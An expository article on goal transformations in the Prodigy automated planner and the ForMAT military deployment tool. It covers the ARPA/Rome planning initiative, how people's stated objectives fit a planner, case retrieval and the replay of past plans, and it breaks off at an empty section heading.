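# Goal transformations in the Prodigy and ForMAT military planning systems

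## Two planning systems and the military programme behind them

In artificial intelligence, a goal transformation is a change to a plan's goals in response to changed circumstances. A person or a program may replace a goal with a related one, add a goal or drop one. Research on goal transformations in the second half of the 1990s centred on two systems, Prodigy and ForMAT. Prodigy, an automated planner from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, takes a description of the present situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. ForMAT, short for Force Management and Analysis Tool, helped military staff decide which forces to send to a crisis, mainly by letting them look up and reuse earlier plans.

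Planners like Prodigy normally took the goal as given, and failed if no sequence of actions reached it. When people can't reach a goal, they usually change it. An officer who cannot find enough aircraft for a full relief force will ask whether a smaller force would do, or whether the force could arrive a week later. The researchers wanted software that could help with such changes or make them itself. A US military programme funded their work and supplied many of the problems they worked on.

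### The Planning Initiative

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) and Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre in upstate New York, sponsored the ARPA/Rome Laboratory Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative (ARPI). According to *The ARPA-Rome Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative* (Cross and Owens, 1995), the programme aimed to develop general-purpose AI tools for planning, scheduling and resource allocation, and to improve planning for crises. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) counted three phases of research between 1989 and 1998 and put the total commitment at about $66 million. *The Common Prototyping Environment* (1997), the final report by BBN Systems and Technology, the contractor that ran the programme's shared software, lists a workshop in December 1989, a launch in January 1990 and a kickoff meeting in February 1991.

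The initiative's best-known product was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which BBN and two other companies built for the staff who schedule military transport. In 1990 the team redirected it to support Desert Shield, the build-up before the Gulf War. According to BBN Systems and Technology, DART cut routine plan analysis from three days to one. Tate cites a Commerce Department report which estimated that this one deployment repaid thirty years of government investment in AI. That estimate has no bearing on Prodigy or ForMAT. DART helped people revise transport plans, and BBN's team did most of the wartime work on it before the initiative's kickoff meeting.

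The initiative had three tiers. University groups mostly worked on basic techniques, industrial laboratories tried to combine those techniques into larger systems, and a third tier of projects took the results to military users as demonstrations and prototypes. The obvious weak point was moving work from one tier to the next, because dozens of researchers at many sites were writing programs that had never had to exchange data.

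In 1992 BBN and its partner, ISX Corporation, introduced the technology integration experiment, in which two or more contractors joined their programs, stated in advance what improvement they expected, and finished with a "final exam" that measured performance against a baseline. In one of the first six, a program from General Electric's research laboratory drew on past cases to pick military units for roles in a plan, while a planner from SRI International generated the plan. Bienkowski (1996), in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development*, reported on SRI's part in four such experiments. She thought them useful because they made developers meet the requirements of somebody else's system. As a result of one experiment, General Electric's program for reasoning about time became a permanent part of SRI's planner.

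Bienkowski also wrote that SRI's demonstration of its planner to US Central Command and the Pentagon in early 1992 established feasibility but not operational effectiveness. The same caution applies to the pairing of ForMAT with Prodigy, which began as one of these integration experiments.

### How Prodigy4.0 builds a plan

Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived Prodigy as a testbed for machine learning, to see whether a planner could improve with experience. Prodigy4.0 is the version relevant to goal transformations. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) explains it using the operations of a drill press, and a simplified version of that example is enough to show the planner's whole cycle.

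Suppose there is one metal part, `part-1`, and two drill bits of the sort that makes a small guiding spot on a surface, `drill-1` and `drill-2`. The state is the list of facts that currently hold:

- `part-holder-empty`
- `holding-tool drill-1`

The goal is `has-spot part-1`. Like every goal in Prodigy, it consists of a predicate (`has-spot`) and its arguments (`part-1`). The planner has two operators. Each describes an action by what must be true before it and what it changes. Words in angle brackets are variables.

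| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| `put-part <part>` | `part-holder-empty` | adds `holding-part <part>`, deletes `part-holder-empty` |
| `drill-spot <part> <bit>` | `holding-part <part>` and `holding-tool <bit>` | adds `has-spot <part>` |

Prodigy compares the goal with the state and finds that `has-spot part-1` is not yet true. It looks for an operator with that effect, and only `drill-spot` has it. The goal settles the value of one variable, `<part>`, but leaves `<bit>` open, so the planner must pick a binding, meaning a particular object to stand in for the variable. Say it picks `drill-1`. One precondition of the step already holds, because `drill-1` is in the machine. The other, `holding-part part-1`, does not, and it becomes a subgoal. The operator `put-part` achieves it, and the only precondition of `put-part` is an empty part holder, which the state contains. The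 resulting plan has two steps:

1. `put-part part-1`
2. `drill-spot part-1 drill-1`

On larger problems, Prodigy makes the same kinds of choices repeatedly. It selects a pending goal, then an operator that would achieve it, then bindings for the operator's remaining variables. A wrong choice can lead to a dead end. If Prodigy had bound `<bit>` to `drill-2`, it would have needed that bit in the machine, and neither operator can put it there. It would then have backtracked and tried the other bit. By default, Prodigy searches depth-first, following one line of choices as far as it goes before trying another, but the user or a learning module can supply control rules to guide the search. A sensible rule for the drill press would prefer whichever bit is already mounted.

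At each turn, Prodigy also chooses whether to add a step to the plan or apply one it has already selected, which is why it keeps an unfinished plan in two pieces. The tail plan grows backwards from the goal and holds steps that Prodigy has selected to achieve something the plan needs, but has not yet put in a fixed order. The head plan grows forwards from the initial state and holds steps whose order is fixed and whose effects Prodigy has already worked out. Just after Prodigy picks `drill-spot`, the head plan is empty and the tail plan contains only that step. There is a gap between the two because no step yet puts the part in the holder. Adding `put-part` to the tail plan closes the gap. Prodigy can then apply `put-part` by moving it to the end of the head plan and updating the state, so that `holding-part part-1` becomes true and `part-holder-empty` is removed. It then applies `drill-spot`,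 finds that the goal is true in the new state, and stops with the head plan as its solution.

All of this happens inside the program, so the planner can restore the earlier state if a simulated step proves to be a mistake. In *FLECS*, Veloso and Stone extended Prodigy4.0 to study the trade-off between applying steps early and continuing to work backwards. A planner that applies steps early always has an up-to-date state, so it makes better-informed choices of operators and objects, but it also commits early to an order that it may have to undo. They found that neither always applying steps early nor always delaying them worked best on every kind of problem.

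In its basic cycle, Prodigy4.0 moves a step to the head plan only when the step's preconditions hold, and it stops only when the goal statement is true. Nothing in this cycle can change the goal. Any plan it returns is correct, but only for the world as it was first described to the planner.

### What classical planning assumed

Most planning research of the period relied on simplifications of this sort. Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, set out three of them:

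- The world is static. Nothing changes while the planner is at work or between planning and execution, and during execution the only changes come from the plan's own actions.
- The world is determinate. The planner knows every relevant fact, and each action has a definite outcome.
- Goals are categorical. A goal is either met or not, with no credit for coming close.

These can fail even at the drill press. If a colleague takes `drill-1` while Prodigy is still planning, the two-step plan is faulty and the planner cannot detect the change. If both bits are broken, Prodigy4.0 reports that it can find no plan, whereas a machinist might ask whether a punch mark would do instead of a drilled spot.

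Other groups had loosened some of the assumptions. Conditional planners handled missing information, probabilistic planners handled uncertain outcomes, and decision-theoretic planners scored outcomes by utility instead of treating goals as all-or-nothing. Veloso, Pollack and Cox judged that the assumption of a static world had received less attention. They were interested in changes that occur during planning, which matter a great deal when planning takes a long time. For example, a vacation or a large military operation can take hours or days to plan, with news arriving throughout.

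The work on goal transformations challenged a further assumption, too basic to appear on their list, that a planner should still be pursuing at the end the goal it was given at the start. Transforming goals differs from partial satisfaction, where a utility-based planner can rate one outcome at 70 per cent of the value of another. A planner that transforms goals can keep each goal categorical, so that it is either met or not, and change which goal it pursues. This suited Prodigy because its cycle needs a definite condition to test for, and a replacement goal is just another condition.

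### ForMAT, force modules and the TPFDD

In military deployment, both the situation and the objective change often. The central document is the Time Phased Force Deployment Data (TPFDD), a file that specifies which forces and supplies move, from where to where, when, and by what kind of transport. Mulvehill, Hyde and Rager (2001), in *Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE)*, describe how staffs use it. Early on, an entry may be generic, such as "fighter aircraft", and planners replace it with an actual unit as the plan matures. They must then check whether the logistics are workable and whether the available transport can carry everything in time. A finished plan may go unused for years until it is needed, usually in a crisis, and by then it generally has to be changed to fit the circumstances.

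A TPFDD is long and tedious to write from scratch, so planners build it from force modules. Each module is a reusable group of combat units and their supporting units, often with the supplies and replacement personnel to sustain them for at least 30 days. One module in the JADE report represents the forces of the 45th Support Group, bound for Honduras in the response to Hurricane Mitch, which struck Central America in 1998. It has 19 entries, each with its own unit line number. The entries include a heavy engineer battalion, a medium helicopter company, an air ambulance unit and a laundry service. Modules can also contain other modules, so a planner can treat a whole evacuation force as one item or change individual parts of it.

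Planners used ForMAT to build, store and search for these modules. Alice Mulvehill, the researcher most closely associated with it, worked on it first at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and later at BBN. It started as a way to collect expert knowledge about how forces deploy, and grew into a planning tool as users responded to it. Its method is case-based, meaning that the planner finds an old solution to a similar problem and adapts it. To make that possible, ForMAT attaches features to each module, such as its destination, its functions and the mission tasks it supports. The Hurricane Mitch module, for example, lists "disaster relief" and "construct bypass" as goals. Mulvehill and Caroli's *JADE* gives the size of the collection in 1999 as 33 TPFDDs, 431 force modules and 17,169 unit line numbers.

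A standard TPFDD records what moves and when but does not explicitly link movements to their purpose, so it is hard to tell which parts of a deployment a change of mission affects. ForMAT's goal labels let planners record that link. However, a label on a force module is much looser than a goal in Prodigy, which has a definite logical form and a set of operators that can achieve it.

### Deployment advice and air campaigns

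Two separate lines of research grew from this material, and later accounts tend to run them together.

One experiment joined ForMAT to Prodigy/Analogy, an extended Prodigy that can also reuse its own past plans, to support force deployment planning. A linking program passed the mission's goals and facts about the situation from ForMAT to Prodigy. The user then received Prodigy's output as advice on which old plans or force modules might fit and what needed changing in them. Mulvehill and colleagues write that Prodigy could generate an entire deployment plan, but in their system it only made suggestions, and the user made the final decision on what went where. Bienkowski observed that SRI's experiments were simpler because its planner could call the other programs as subroutines, whereas ForMAT and Prodigy/Analogy were independent systems that exchanged messages while a person worked.

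The other line of work used Prodigy alone, in a test domain about air campaigns that Veloso and colleagues called a "realistic simple military domain". A typical top-level goal there is to make a river impassable. The operator for this goal requires every crossing that troops could use to be destroyed, so Prodigy adopts a subgoal for each bridge it knows about. If another bridge is reported during planning, a monitor (a watch on one fact about the world) alerts the planner, which adds a subgoal for that bridge too. This work involved no ForMAT user or force modules, and Prodigy changed its goals automatically.

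Military planners distinguish between deployment plans, which get forces and supplies to the right place in time, and employment plans, which cover what the forces do to counter the enemy. ForMAT deals with deployment, while Prodigy's problems about bridges and rivers concern employment.

The two lines of work became confused, understandably, because Manuela Veloso and Michael Cox of Carnegie Mellon worked on both, both centred on the same planner, and much of the money came from the same agencies. The initiative also turned towards air campaigns in its later years, with a planning tool from ISX that SRI connected to its own planner in another integration experiment. That tool is separate from Prodigy's test domain. The confusion matters because the two lines produced different kinds of evidence. Timings from Prodigy's experiments do not show whether an officer would welcome its advice, and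 the reactions of JADE's users do not test automatic goal changes in an air campaign.

In order of date, the main publications run as follows:

- 1994 to 1996, deployment. The first papers on ForMAT describe it as an aid to collecting knowledge about forces and then as a tool for building, retrieving and revising deployment plans. By 1996 the Carnegie Mellon group was working towards a connection with Prodigy/Analogy.
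- 1997, deployment. Veloso (1997), in *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning*, written with Mulvehill and Cox, presented the joined system. "Mixed-initiative" means that a person and a program both propose and decide parts of the plan. Cox and Veloso (1997) discussed the interface such a partnership needs, and in October Cox and Veloso (1997), in *Controlling for Unexpected Goals when Planning in a Mixed-Initiative Setting*, turned to goals that the planner does not expect.
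- 1998, Prodigy alone. Veloso, Pollack and Cox published their work on monitoring. Cox and Veloso (1998), in *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, followed with a taxonomy of goal changes, several of which they had implemented and tested in a planner.
- 1999 to 2001, deployment. BBN developed the ForMAT and Prodigy combination into JADE, the Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution, and added a fast knowledge base from the University of Maryland called PARKA. The DARPA programme that had taken over the experiment ended in 1999. The Air Force Research Laboratory and a joint DARPA office then paid for attempts to move JADE into operational use, and BBN delivered its final report in August 2001.

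## How people stated objectives and what the planner could accept

A program can change an objective only if it is in a form the program can work on, and the goals people gave Prodigy through ForMAT were not always in that form. Cox and Veloso's 1997 paper on unexpected goals describes three mismatches. Users might name actions to carry out instead of conditions to achieve. Their goals ranged from very abstract to very specific. They might also list top-level goals together with subgoals, which matter only as a way of reaching other goals. Cox and Veloso attributed these mismatches to the freedom a mixed-initiative system gives its users, which traditional planners had not had to handle.

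The later JADE system provides an example of such a list. For the Hurricane Mitch deployment, its suggestions window prompts the user to find or build a force module for each of five goals: `TEMP-BRIDGES`, `CONSTRUCT-BYPASS`, `SEND-TROOPS`, `HUMANITARIAN-ASSISTANCE` and `DISASTER-RELIEF`. Mulvehill and colleagues present this as an ordinary screen and do not discuss the form of the goals, but the list seems to contain all three mismatches. Sending troops is an action, humanitarian assistance could cover almost anything, and temporary bridges are presumably a means of getting relief through. An officer could easily understand the list, but Prodigy requires goals to be conditions that it can compare with a state.

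### A request for help on Kauai

Mulvehill and colleagues also describe a task a novice might face in an exercise, planning a humanitarian mission that "provides medical support and airlift to hurricane victims in Kauai". They observed that users tended to enter such a request through JADE's Goal Editor, by clicking on words in the mission guidance. This produces five attribute-value pairs, including `function = medical` and `mode = airlift`.

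ForMAT can use the five pairs as they stand because it treats them as alternatives and looks for old force modules that match at least one. Prodigy requires all the goals it accepts to be true together at the end of the plan, so it matters which of the five pairs are actually goals.

A small made-up domain is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that two medical units, `surgical-team-1` and `air-ambulance-1`, are on the neighbouring island of Oahu, and that Kauai's airfield and seaport are both open. There are two operators:

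| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| `airlift <unit> <from> <to>` | `at <unit> <from>` and `airfield-open <to>` | adds `at <unit> <to>`, deletes `at <unit> <from>` |
| `sealift <unit> <from> <to>` | `at <unit> <from>` and `port-open <to>` | adds `at <unit> <to>`, deletes `at <unit> <from>` |

Besides operators, Mulvehill and Caroli list two other parts of Prodigy's description of a domain. One is a hierarchy of object classes, which can put both units in the class `medical-unit`. The other is a set of inference rules. An inference rule looks like an operator but doesn't represent an action. It adds a conclusion to the state when certain facts hold. Here, one rule could add `medical-support <place>` whenever a medical unit is at that place.

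Cox and Veloso reported that Prodigy met all three challenges once they joined it to ForMAT. The Kauai domain shows some ways to meet them in Prodigy's language, though the joined system may have used others.

### Actions in place of states

Suppose the user's word "airlift" reaches Prodigy as a goal. Prodigy does not find it among the facts of the state, so it looks for an operator that has `airlift` as an effect. There is none, because `airlift` names an operator, not a condition. The search fails at once, even though the domain contains the action the user asked for. Researchers on software agents distinguish procedural goals, which are to do something, from declarative goals, which are to bring about a state of affairs. Prodigy's basic cycle handles only declarative goals.

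The simplest fix is to replace the action with its main effect. "Airlift a medical unit to Kauai" becomes `at <unit> kauai`, with `<unit>` restricted to medical units. Prodigy can plan for this goal, but the goal no longer specifies air transport. The `sealift` action has the same effect, so Prodigy may well choose it. This is harmless if the user only meant that the unit should get there, but it is a serious error if people will die before the ship arrives.

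This repair also causes a problem if a medical unit is already on Kauai, because the goal is then true from the start and Prodigy returns an empty plan. Someone who asks to send help to a place that already has some probably wants more. For example, one task in the Hurricane Mitch guidance was to reinforce existing operations, and a goal that only required troops to be present would already have been met.

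Another approach is to record the action in the state. The `airlift` operator gets an extra effect, `airlifted <unit> <to>`, which no other operator can add. This effect becomes the goal, so Prodigy must use an aircraft. However, the record stays true whatever happens afterwards, so a plan that flew the unit in and then shipped it out again would still count as a success. A user who names an action often wants both the action and its lasting result, which takes two conditions to express.

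### Goals that are too vague or too specific

"Medical support" does not identify a specific unit, and a planner that matches symbols literally will not find `at medical-unit kauai` in a state that contains `at air-ambulance-1 kauai`. Prodigy can use the class hierarchy to get around this by treating a class name as a variable that any member of the class can fill. The goal is then to have any medical unit on Kauai, and Prodigy chooses one the same way it binds any other variable.

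The word "humanitarian" is harder to handle because the predicate itself is vague, and choosing a specific object won't make it definite. Someone has to define what counts as humanitarian aid. An inference rule could add `humanitarian-aid <place>` whenever `medical-support <place>` holds, and Prodigy could then work backwards from the vague condition to the definite one. Other rules could add the same condition when food or clean water is supplied.

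JADE's parser turned written mission guidance into tasks, but the results could be incomplete. For Hurricane Mitch, it produced entries such as "Humanitarian Assistance", with Honduras in one slot and question marks in another. The task type and country were useful for starting a search through old plans, but they did not form a goal with all its arguments.

A goal that Prodigy can process may still fall well short of what the user intended. Under the rules above, one surgical team is enough to make `humanitarian-aid kauai` true, however many people the hurricane has injured, because the goal specifies no quantity and Prodigy stops as soon as the goal's conditions hold. Whoever wrote the rules also decided in advance what humanitarian aid consists of, perhaps with a different kind of disaster in mind. A user who sees only the word "humanitarian" on the screen cannot know this.

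A goal can also be too specific. If the user names `air-ambulance-1` only because it was in the last plan, Prodigy will plan only for that unit and fail if it is unavailable, even if a surgical team is ready. The goal is well formed, so nothing in it shows that the user would have accepted a substitute.

### Top-level goals and subgoals in one list

Prodigy normally generates subgoals itself. If a user lists a subgoal along with the goals, Prodigy treats it as another goal that must hold at the end of the plan.

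One result is wasted effort. Suppose the list contains `medical-support kauai` and `at air-ambulance-1 kauai`, and the user meant the second as the way to achieve the first. If Prodigy starts with medical support, it may pick the surgical team and fly it over, then have to send the air ambulance company from Oahu too. If it took the goals in the other order, the first trip would satisfy both. A control rule can prevent the duplication by making Prodigy prefer to bind an object that would also satisfy another goal on the list.

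A subgoal causes a worse problem when the plan needs it only temporarily. At the drill press, the part holder has to be empty before a part can go in. If a user lists `part-holder-empty` along with `has-spot part-1`, Prodigy finds no plan, because putting the part in the holder makes the first condition false and neither operator can make it true again. The successful two-step plan meets both conditions, but never at the same time. Changing the search order does not help. Prodigy needs information that `part-holder-empty` is only a step toward `has-spot part-1`.

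In the combined system, Veloso and her co-authors let users specify objectives and link them, so that the system could capture the rationale of a plan and reuse it. A link from airlift to medical support would record that the airlift was meant to provide that support. If a hospital ship then arrived and made the support unnecessary, the airlift could be dropped too. Without the link, the airlift would remain as a separate objective.

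Guessing such links would be risky for a program, since the same words can express a means or an end. An officer who lists temporary bridges may want them only for relief trucks, in which case helicopters might do instead. Or the bridges may be for residents, who will still need to cross the river after the trucks have left.

People in the military have good reasons to mix levels when they state objectives. *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions*, a paper on tools for air campaigns, describes plans as hierarchies in which staff break strategic objectives down, layer by layer, until each one corresponds to a specific aircraft flying one mission. A commander's subgoal is the whole objective for someone further down. The paper also reports that military planners feel they need control over each element of a plan and want to understand the reason for each breakdown. Such planners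 will not always be content to state the top-level goal and leave the rest to Prodigy.

### The request in a form Prodigy could use

The table below shows the Kauai request with these repairs. The first two columns follow the example from Mulvehill and colleagues, and the third is one possible translation into the made-up domain.

| User's wording | Entry in the Goal Editor | Form for the planner |
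|---|---|---|
| humanitarian mission | `mission-type = humanitarian` | top-level goal `humanitarian-aid kauai` |
| medical support | `function = medical` | subgoal `medical-support kauai`, which any medical unit can satisfy |
| airlift | `mode = airlift` | control rule that prefers `airlift` to `sealift` |
| hurricane victims | `threat = hurricane` | fact about the situation, not a goal |
| in Kauai | `destination = Kauai` | argument of the goals |

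Only one of the five entries becomes a top-level goal. Prodigy starts from `humanitarian-aid kauai` and uses the inference rules to work backward to `medical-support kauai`, then to the need for a medical unit on the island. It picks a unit, say `air-ambulance-1`, and the control rule steers it to `airlift`. Both preconditions hold, so the plan has a single step, `airlift air-ambulance-1 oahu kauai`. Once Prodigy applies that step, the two inference rules make the top-level goal true.

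The most debatable entry in the table treats "airlift" as a preference, which can be dropped when no aircraft can land. If the user meant that the unit must go by air, `airlifted <unit> kauai` should be one of the top-level goals, with the same unit in both places. The wording of the request doesn't show which the user meant.

### Interpreting a goal and changing it

None of this is goal transformation yet. When Prodigy chooses an air ambulance company to meet the goal "medical support", it fills in a detail the user left open. Any plan that delivers the company also delivers the medical support the user asked for. The world has not changed, and the original goal still applies.

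If the hurricane closes the airfield and airlift was only a preference, Prodigy can send the unit by sea. This is a plan transformation, because the steps change while the top-level goal stays the same. If airlift was a top-level goal, no plan exists, and somebody has to drop or replace that goal. The event and the remedy are the same in both cases, but the objective changes only in the second, solely because of how someone recorded one word of the request.

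The two activities are easy to confuse because both can move along the same hierarchy of classes. If the user asked for `air-ambulance-1` by name and the company turns out to be unavailable, a program might look for any medical unit instead. This is a goal transformation, specifically an argument abstraction, because it replaces a specific argument with a more general one in response to a change in the world. Unlike filling in a detail, it risks giving the user the wrong kind of unit, since a surgical team can satisfy the new goal without providing the helicopters they asked for.

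A program that can't distinguish a vague request from a flexible one may refuse a substitute the user would have welcomed, or choose one the user would have rejected. Asking the user would often resolve the doubt.

### Different ways of planning

Even with the goals in order, a person and Prodigy plan differently. In *Supporting Combined Human and Machine Planning*, Cox and Veloso (1997) sorted the difficulties they met into three groups: the different planning paradigms that people and machines follow; the display of the plan and the planning process, which they called complex but necessary; and problems concerning the human users.

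Cox and Veloso observed that people often plan from cases. An officer facing a hurricane on Kauai is likely to look for the plan from the last hurricane and alter it, whereas Prodigy's basic method makes no use of earlier plans. They thought Prodigy/Analogy, which can plan either way, was a suitable framework for combining the two approaches. The officer and the program can then both start from an old plan, but they may need different information from it. The officer may remember it as a set of units that worked well together, while Prodigy/Analogy stores it with the rationale for the decisions that produced it.

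Even a simple finished plan can be hard to explain in a display. The Kauai plan is only one line long, but to see why it contains that line, a user would need to follow two inference rules, a choice between two units and a preference between two operators. A larger problem would also involve abandoned attempts, and steps that Prodigy selected in roughly the reverse of the order in which someone would carry them out. A display that omits all this gives the user little basis for correcting a bad choice, but the user would have to understand search to follow a display that includes everything.

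Later work suggests that presenting planning to users as search may be a mistake. Cox and Zhang (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, compared an interface that did this with one in which users moved goals around to balance resources against changing conditions. Many users did better with the second, which did not require them to know how the planner worked. The result supports the earlier judgement that the choice of display matters, though it does not show how well the 1997 interface served its users.

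The JADE developers found that they had overestimated how much the typical user knew about deployment planning. Novices often could not interpret the codes in a TPFDD, so JADE translated many of them into English, and the team added explanations of acronyms to the system and its manuals. Mulvehill and colleagues concluded that the software should use terms the way its users do. Many users were still puzzled by the reuse of old plans and force modules, although this was supposed to be the part of the system closest to the way people plan. The developers advised working from a collection of plans for the user's own kind of mission, such as the one the team had built for Pacific Command.

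## Finding a past plan and adapting it to new objectives

Once an objective such as medical support for Kauai is in a usable form, adapting an old plan may be the quickest way to produce a new one. In ForMAT, the user does most of the adapting. Prodigy/Analogy stores the reasons for each choice in a plan and uses them to work out what has to change. Veloso and her co-authors named the combined system MI-CBP, for mixed-initiative case-based planning.

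### From an objective to a suggestion

The two halves of MI-CBP exchanged messages in real time while the user worked. JADE kept this arrangement, and Mulvehill and colleagues describe it in more detail. Taking the two accounts together, a planning session runs roughly as follows:

1. The user enters the mission's objectives in ForMAT and links them to each other.
2. The linking program, called the Front End, passes the objectives and facts about the situation to Prodigy/Analogy.
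3. Prodigy/Analogy compares them with its own past plans, and suggests force modules or whole plans that look similar.
4. The user searches ForMAT's library, or casebase, and copies suitable force modules into the new plan. In JADE, this means dragging a module from a list to a place on a map.
5. Prodigy/Analogy suggests changes to the copied material, and the user decides what to do about them.

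In JADE, the user works in a client program built around ForMAT. A separate Suggestions server contains Prodigy, its domain description and the Front End, and monitors the user's actions so that its advice fits the work in progress. Another server looks up geographical location codes.

Prodigy can record its own reasons as it searches, but it can't access an officer's reasons for dragging a hospital unit onto a map. The links from the first step supply at least some of those reasons.

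### Exact and generalized queries

ForMAT finds force modules by their attributes and values, such as `destination = Kauai`. An attribute can have several values. For example, the 45th Support Group's module for Hurricane Mitch has at least eight functions, including aviation, maintenance and supply. Users can add any attribute-value pair they find useful, and ForMAT generates others using the rules that translate TPFDD codes into English. One rule evidently turns the country code `HO` into "Honduras".

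An exact query returns modules whose values match those in the query. A generalized query also uses hierarchies of values. If nothing matches `Kauai`, it can move up to a broader value, such as `hawaii`, and return modules for other places under it. Attributes whose values are plain names have no hierarchy, so they can't be generalized this way. ForMAT measures a module's relevance by how similar its attribute-value pairs are to those in the query.

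Mulvehill and colleagues do not list the modules that the Kauai query returned, so here are four made-up ones:

| Module | `mission-type` | `function` | `mode` | `threat` | `destination` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guam medical team | humanitarian | medical | airlift | typhoon | Guam |
| Honduras engineers | humanitarian | engineering | sealift | hurricane | Honduras |
| Oahu evacuation | evacuation | transport | airlift | unrest | Oahu |
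| Turkey port repair | reconstruction | engineering | sealift | earthquake | Turkey |

Suppose that only `threat` and `destination` have hierarchies. Hurricanes and typhoons come under `tropical-cyclone`, and tropical cyclones and earthquakes come under `natural-disaster`. Kauai and Oahu come under `hawaii`, and Hawaii and Guam come under `pacific-islands`. The query specifies a humanitarian mission, a medical function, airlift, a hurricane and Kauai. The next table shows how many of those five pairs each module matches.

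| Module | Exact query | One level up | Two levels up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam medical team | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Honduras engineers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Oahu evacuation | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Turkey port repair | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ForMAT accepts a module that matches any of the five pairs, so the exact query returns the first three. It would return nothing if all five pairs had to match. Going up one level groups the typhoon on Guam with the hurricane, and going up another groups Guam with Kauai. The Guam team then matches all five pairs, although its planners had a different island and storm in mind. At that level the query also returns the port repair in Turkey, which is of little use on Kauai.

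Counting matches is a crude way to rank modules. The Honduras engineers tie with the Oahu evacuation, even though the first is hurricane relief without doctors and the second is unrelated to storms. JADE seems to have had a similar problem. On a screen from the Hurricane Mitch example, an evacuation force for Sri Lanka has the same score, presumably 4 matches, as a module for the 45th Support Group.

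JADE could narrow such a list. When the user accepted a suggestion to include a particular force, the system searched the retrieved modules for it. Mulvehill and colleagues report that this cut the options considerably, but the user still had to choose among those that remained.

Generalizing a query from Kauai to Hawaii broadens the search but leaves the mission objective unchanged. The officer who finds the Guam medical team still has to get medical support to Kauai. If a program instead generalized the goal from `medical-support kauai` to `medical-support hawaii`, a plan that left the doctors on Oahu would count as a success.

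### PARKA and the cost of searching

Case-based planners usually need someone to decide in advance how to index their memory. Kettler and Hendler's CaPER, a case-based planner built on the PARKA knowledge base, searched a large, unindexed memory fast enough to make frequent queries at several levels of detail. Kettler and Hendler expected more specific queries to find plans that needed less adaptation.

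In *High Performance Support for Case-Based Planning Applications*, Hendler, Stoffel and Mulvehill describe applying this to ForMAT. They converted one large TPFDD, with about 6,000 unit line numbers, into a network of about 87,000 assertions and added a hierarchy of concepts such as military units, weapon types and capabilities. PARKA could then search for a single item with certain properties, such as an Army force module with a maintenance function bound for Sri Lanka, or for several items related in a certain way, such as two units from different services with the same destination.

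On a Macintosh, queries of the first kind took 1 to 100 seconds, and queries of the second kind took up to 20 minutes. A parallel computer with 32 processors answered the first kind in under a second and the second in under five seconds. Both the machine and the algorithm had changed, so the gain is not due to the software alone. The group then rewrote PARKA, and on a single workstation the new version took about seven seconds to run the slowest of six test queries on about 1.8 million assertions from an artificial logistics domain.

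JADE used PARKA to store force modules, unit line numbers, country codes and seaports. The developers also tried using it to store the characteristics of each type of unit, but concluded that JADE should get those directly from the existing database or from another deployment tool. PARKA made it practical to search a large library during a crisis, but its timings cover only retrieval, and someone still had to turn the retrieved modules into a plan.

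### Replaying the reasons behind a plan

Prodigy/Analogy adapts an old plan by retracing the reasoning that produced it. Veloso and Carbonell (1993), in *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*, contrast this with the more common method of adjusting the finished plan. A finished plan contains only the steps that worked, but while searching, the planner can also save, with little extra effort, the options it rejects and its reasons for rejecting them.

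For each decision, the planner records its choice, the alternatives, and why it abandoned any that it tried. It also records whether the choice was arbitrary or based on a control rule, an earlier case or advice from a user. To show what each part of the plan is for, it links each operator to the goal it achieves and each subgoal to the operator that needs it.

Veloso and Carbonell illustrate this with a rocket that has to carry two objects from one place to another and cannot return, because the planner has no operator for bringing it back. If the planner launches the rocket with only the first object on board, it can never load the second. The successful plan loads both objects before launch. The stored case holds that plan, the failed alternative, and the cause of the failure. On a similar problem, the planner can rule out an early launch once it has checked that the cause still applies.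 If the new rocket can return, an early launch is worth considering again.

To find a case, Prodigy/Analogy works back through the old plan from each goal to identify the initial facts the plan depended on, then looks for only those facts in the new situation. The weather on the day of the rocket launch would count only if some step had needed it.

Veloso, in *Planning for Complex Tasks*, explains what happens next. At each decision in the old case, the planner tests whether the recorded reasons hold in the new situation:

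- If they hold, it copies the choice and moves on.
- If a step now lacks something it needs, the planner suspends the case while it plans for the missing condition, or it replaces the choice that failed.
- If an old step is no longer necessary, the planner skips it. Its result may already be true, or the new problem may not include the goal it served.

The made-up Kauai domain shows how this works when the objectives differ. Suppose Prodigy/Analogy has a case from a typhoon on Guam, with the goals `medical-support guam` and `clean-water guam`. The goals for Kauai are `medical-support kauai` and `road-open kauai`. Kauai's airfield is open, and the Army has disbanded the surgical team that went to Guam.

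| Step in the Guam plan | Recorded purpose | Result on Kauai |
|---|---|---|
| `clear-airfield guam` | to meet a precondition of `airlift` | skip, because the airfield is already open |
| `airlift surgical-team-1 oahu guam` | to provide medical support | keep `airlift`, change the destination to Kauai and use `air-ambulance-1` |
| `airlift water-unit-1 oahu guam` | to provide clean water | drop, because no current goal requires clean water |

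Two of the three steps are airlifts from Oahu, and only their recorded purposes show that one should be kept and the other removed. The records also show that any medical unit can be used in the second step, so the loss of the surgical team affects the choice of unit but not the use of `airlift`.

The Guam case does not cover `road-open kauai`. Prodigy/Analogy can plan for that goal from scratch, or retrieve a second case that covers it and merge the two. When it merges cases, it has to decide which to follow at each point. It can finish one before starting the next, take a step from each in turn, or choose at random. Veloso favoured the random method as a compromise, because following one case to the end can leave a conflict between goals undetected until late in the search, and alternating works well only if the cases happen to start in the right order. *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations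 through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* describes another planner, DerSNLP, that avoids this decision by replaying all its cases in sequence before it does any new planning.

Replay adapts an old plan to new objectives but does not choose those objectives. In the Kauai example, the clean water goal disappears because the user never asked for clean water there, not because the planner determined that it was unnecessary.

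### What the suggestions changed

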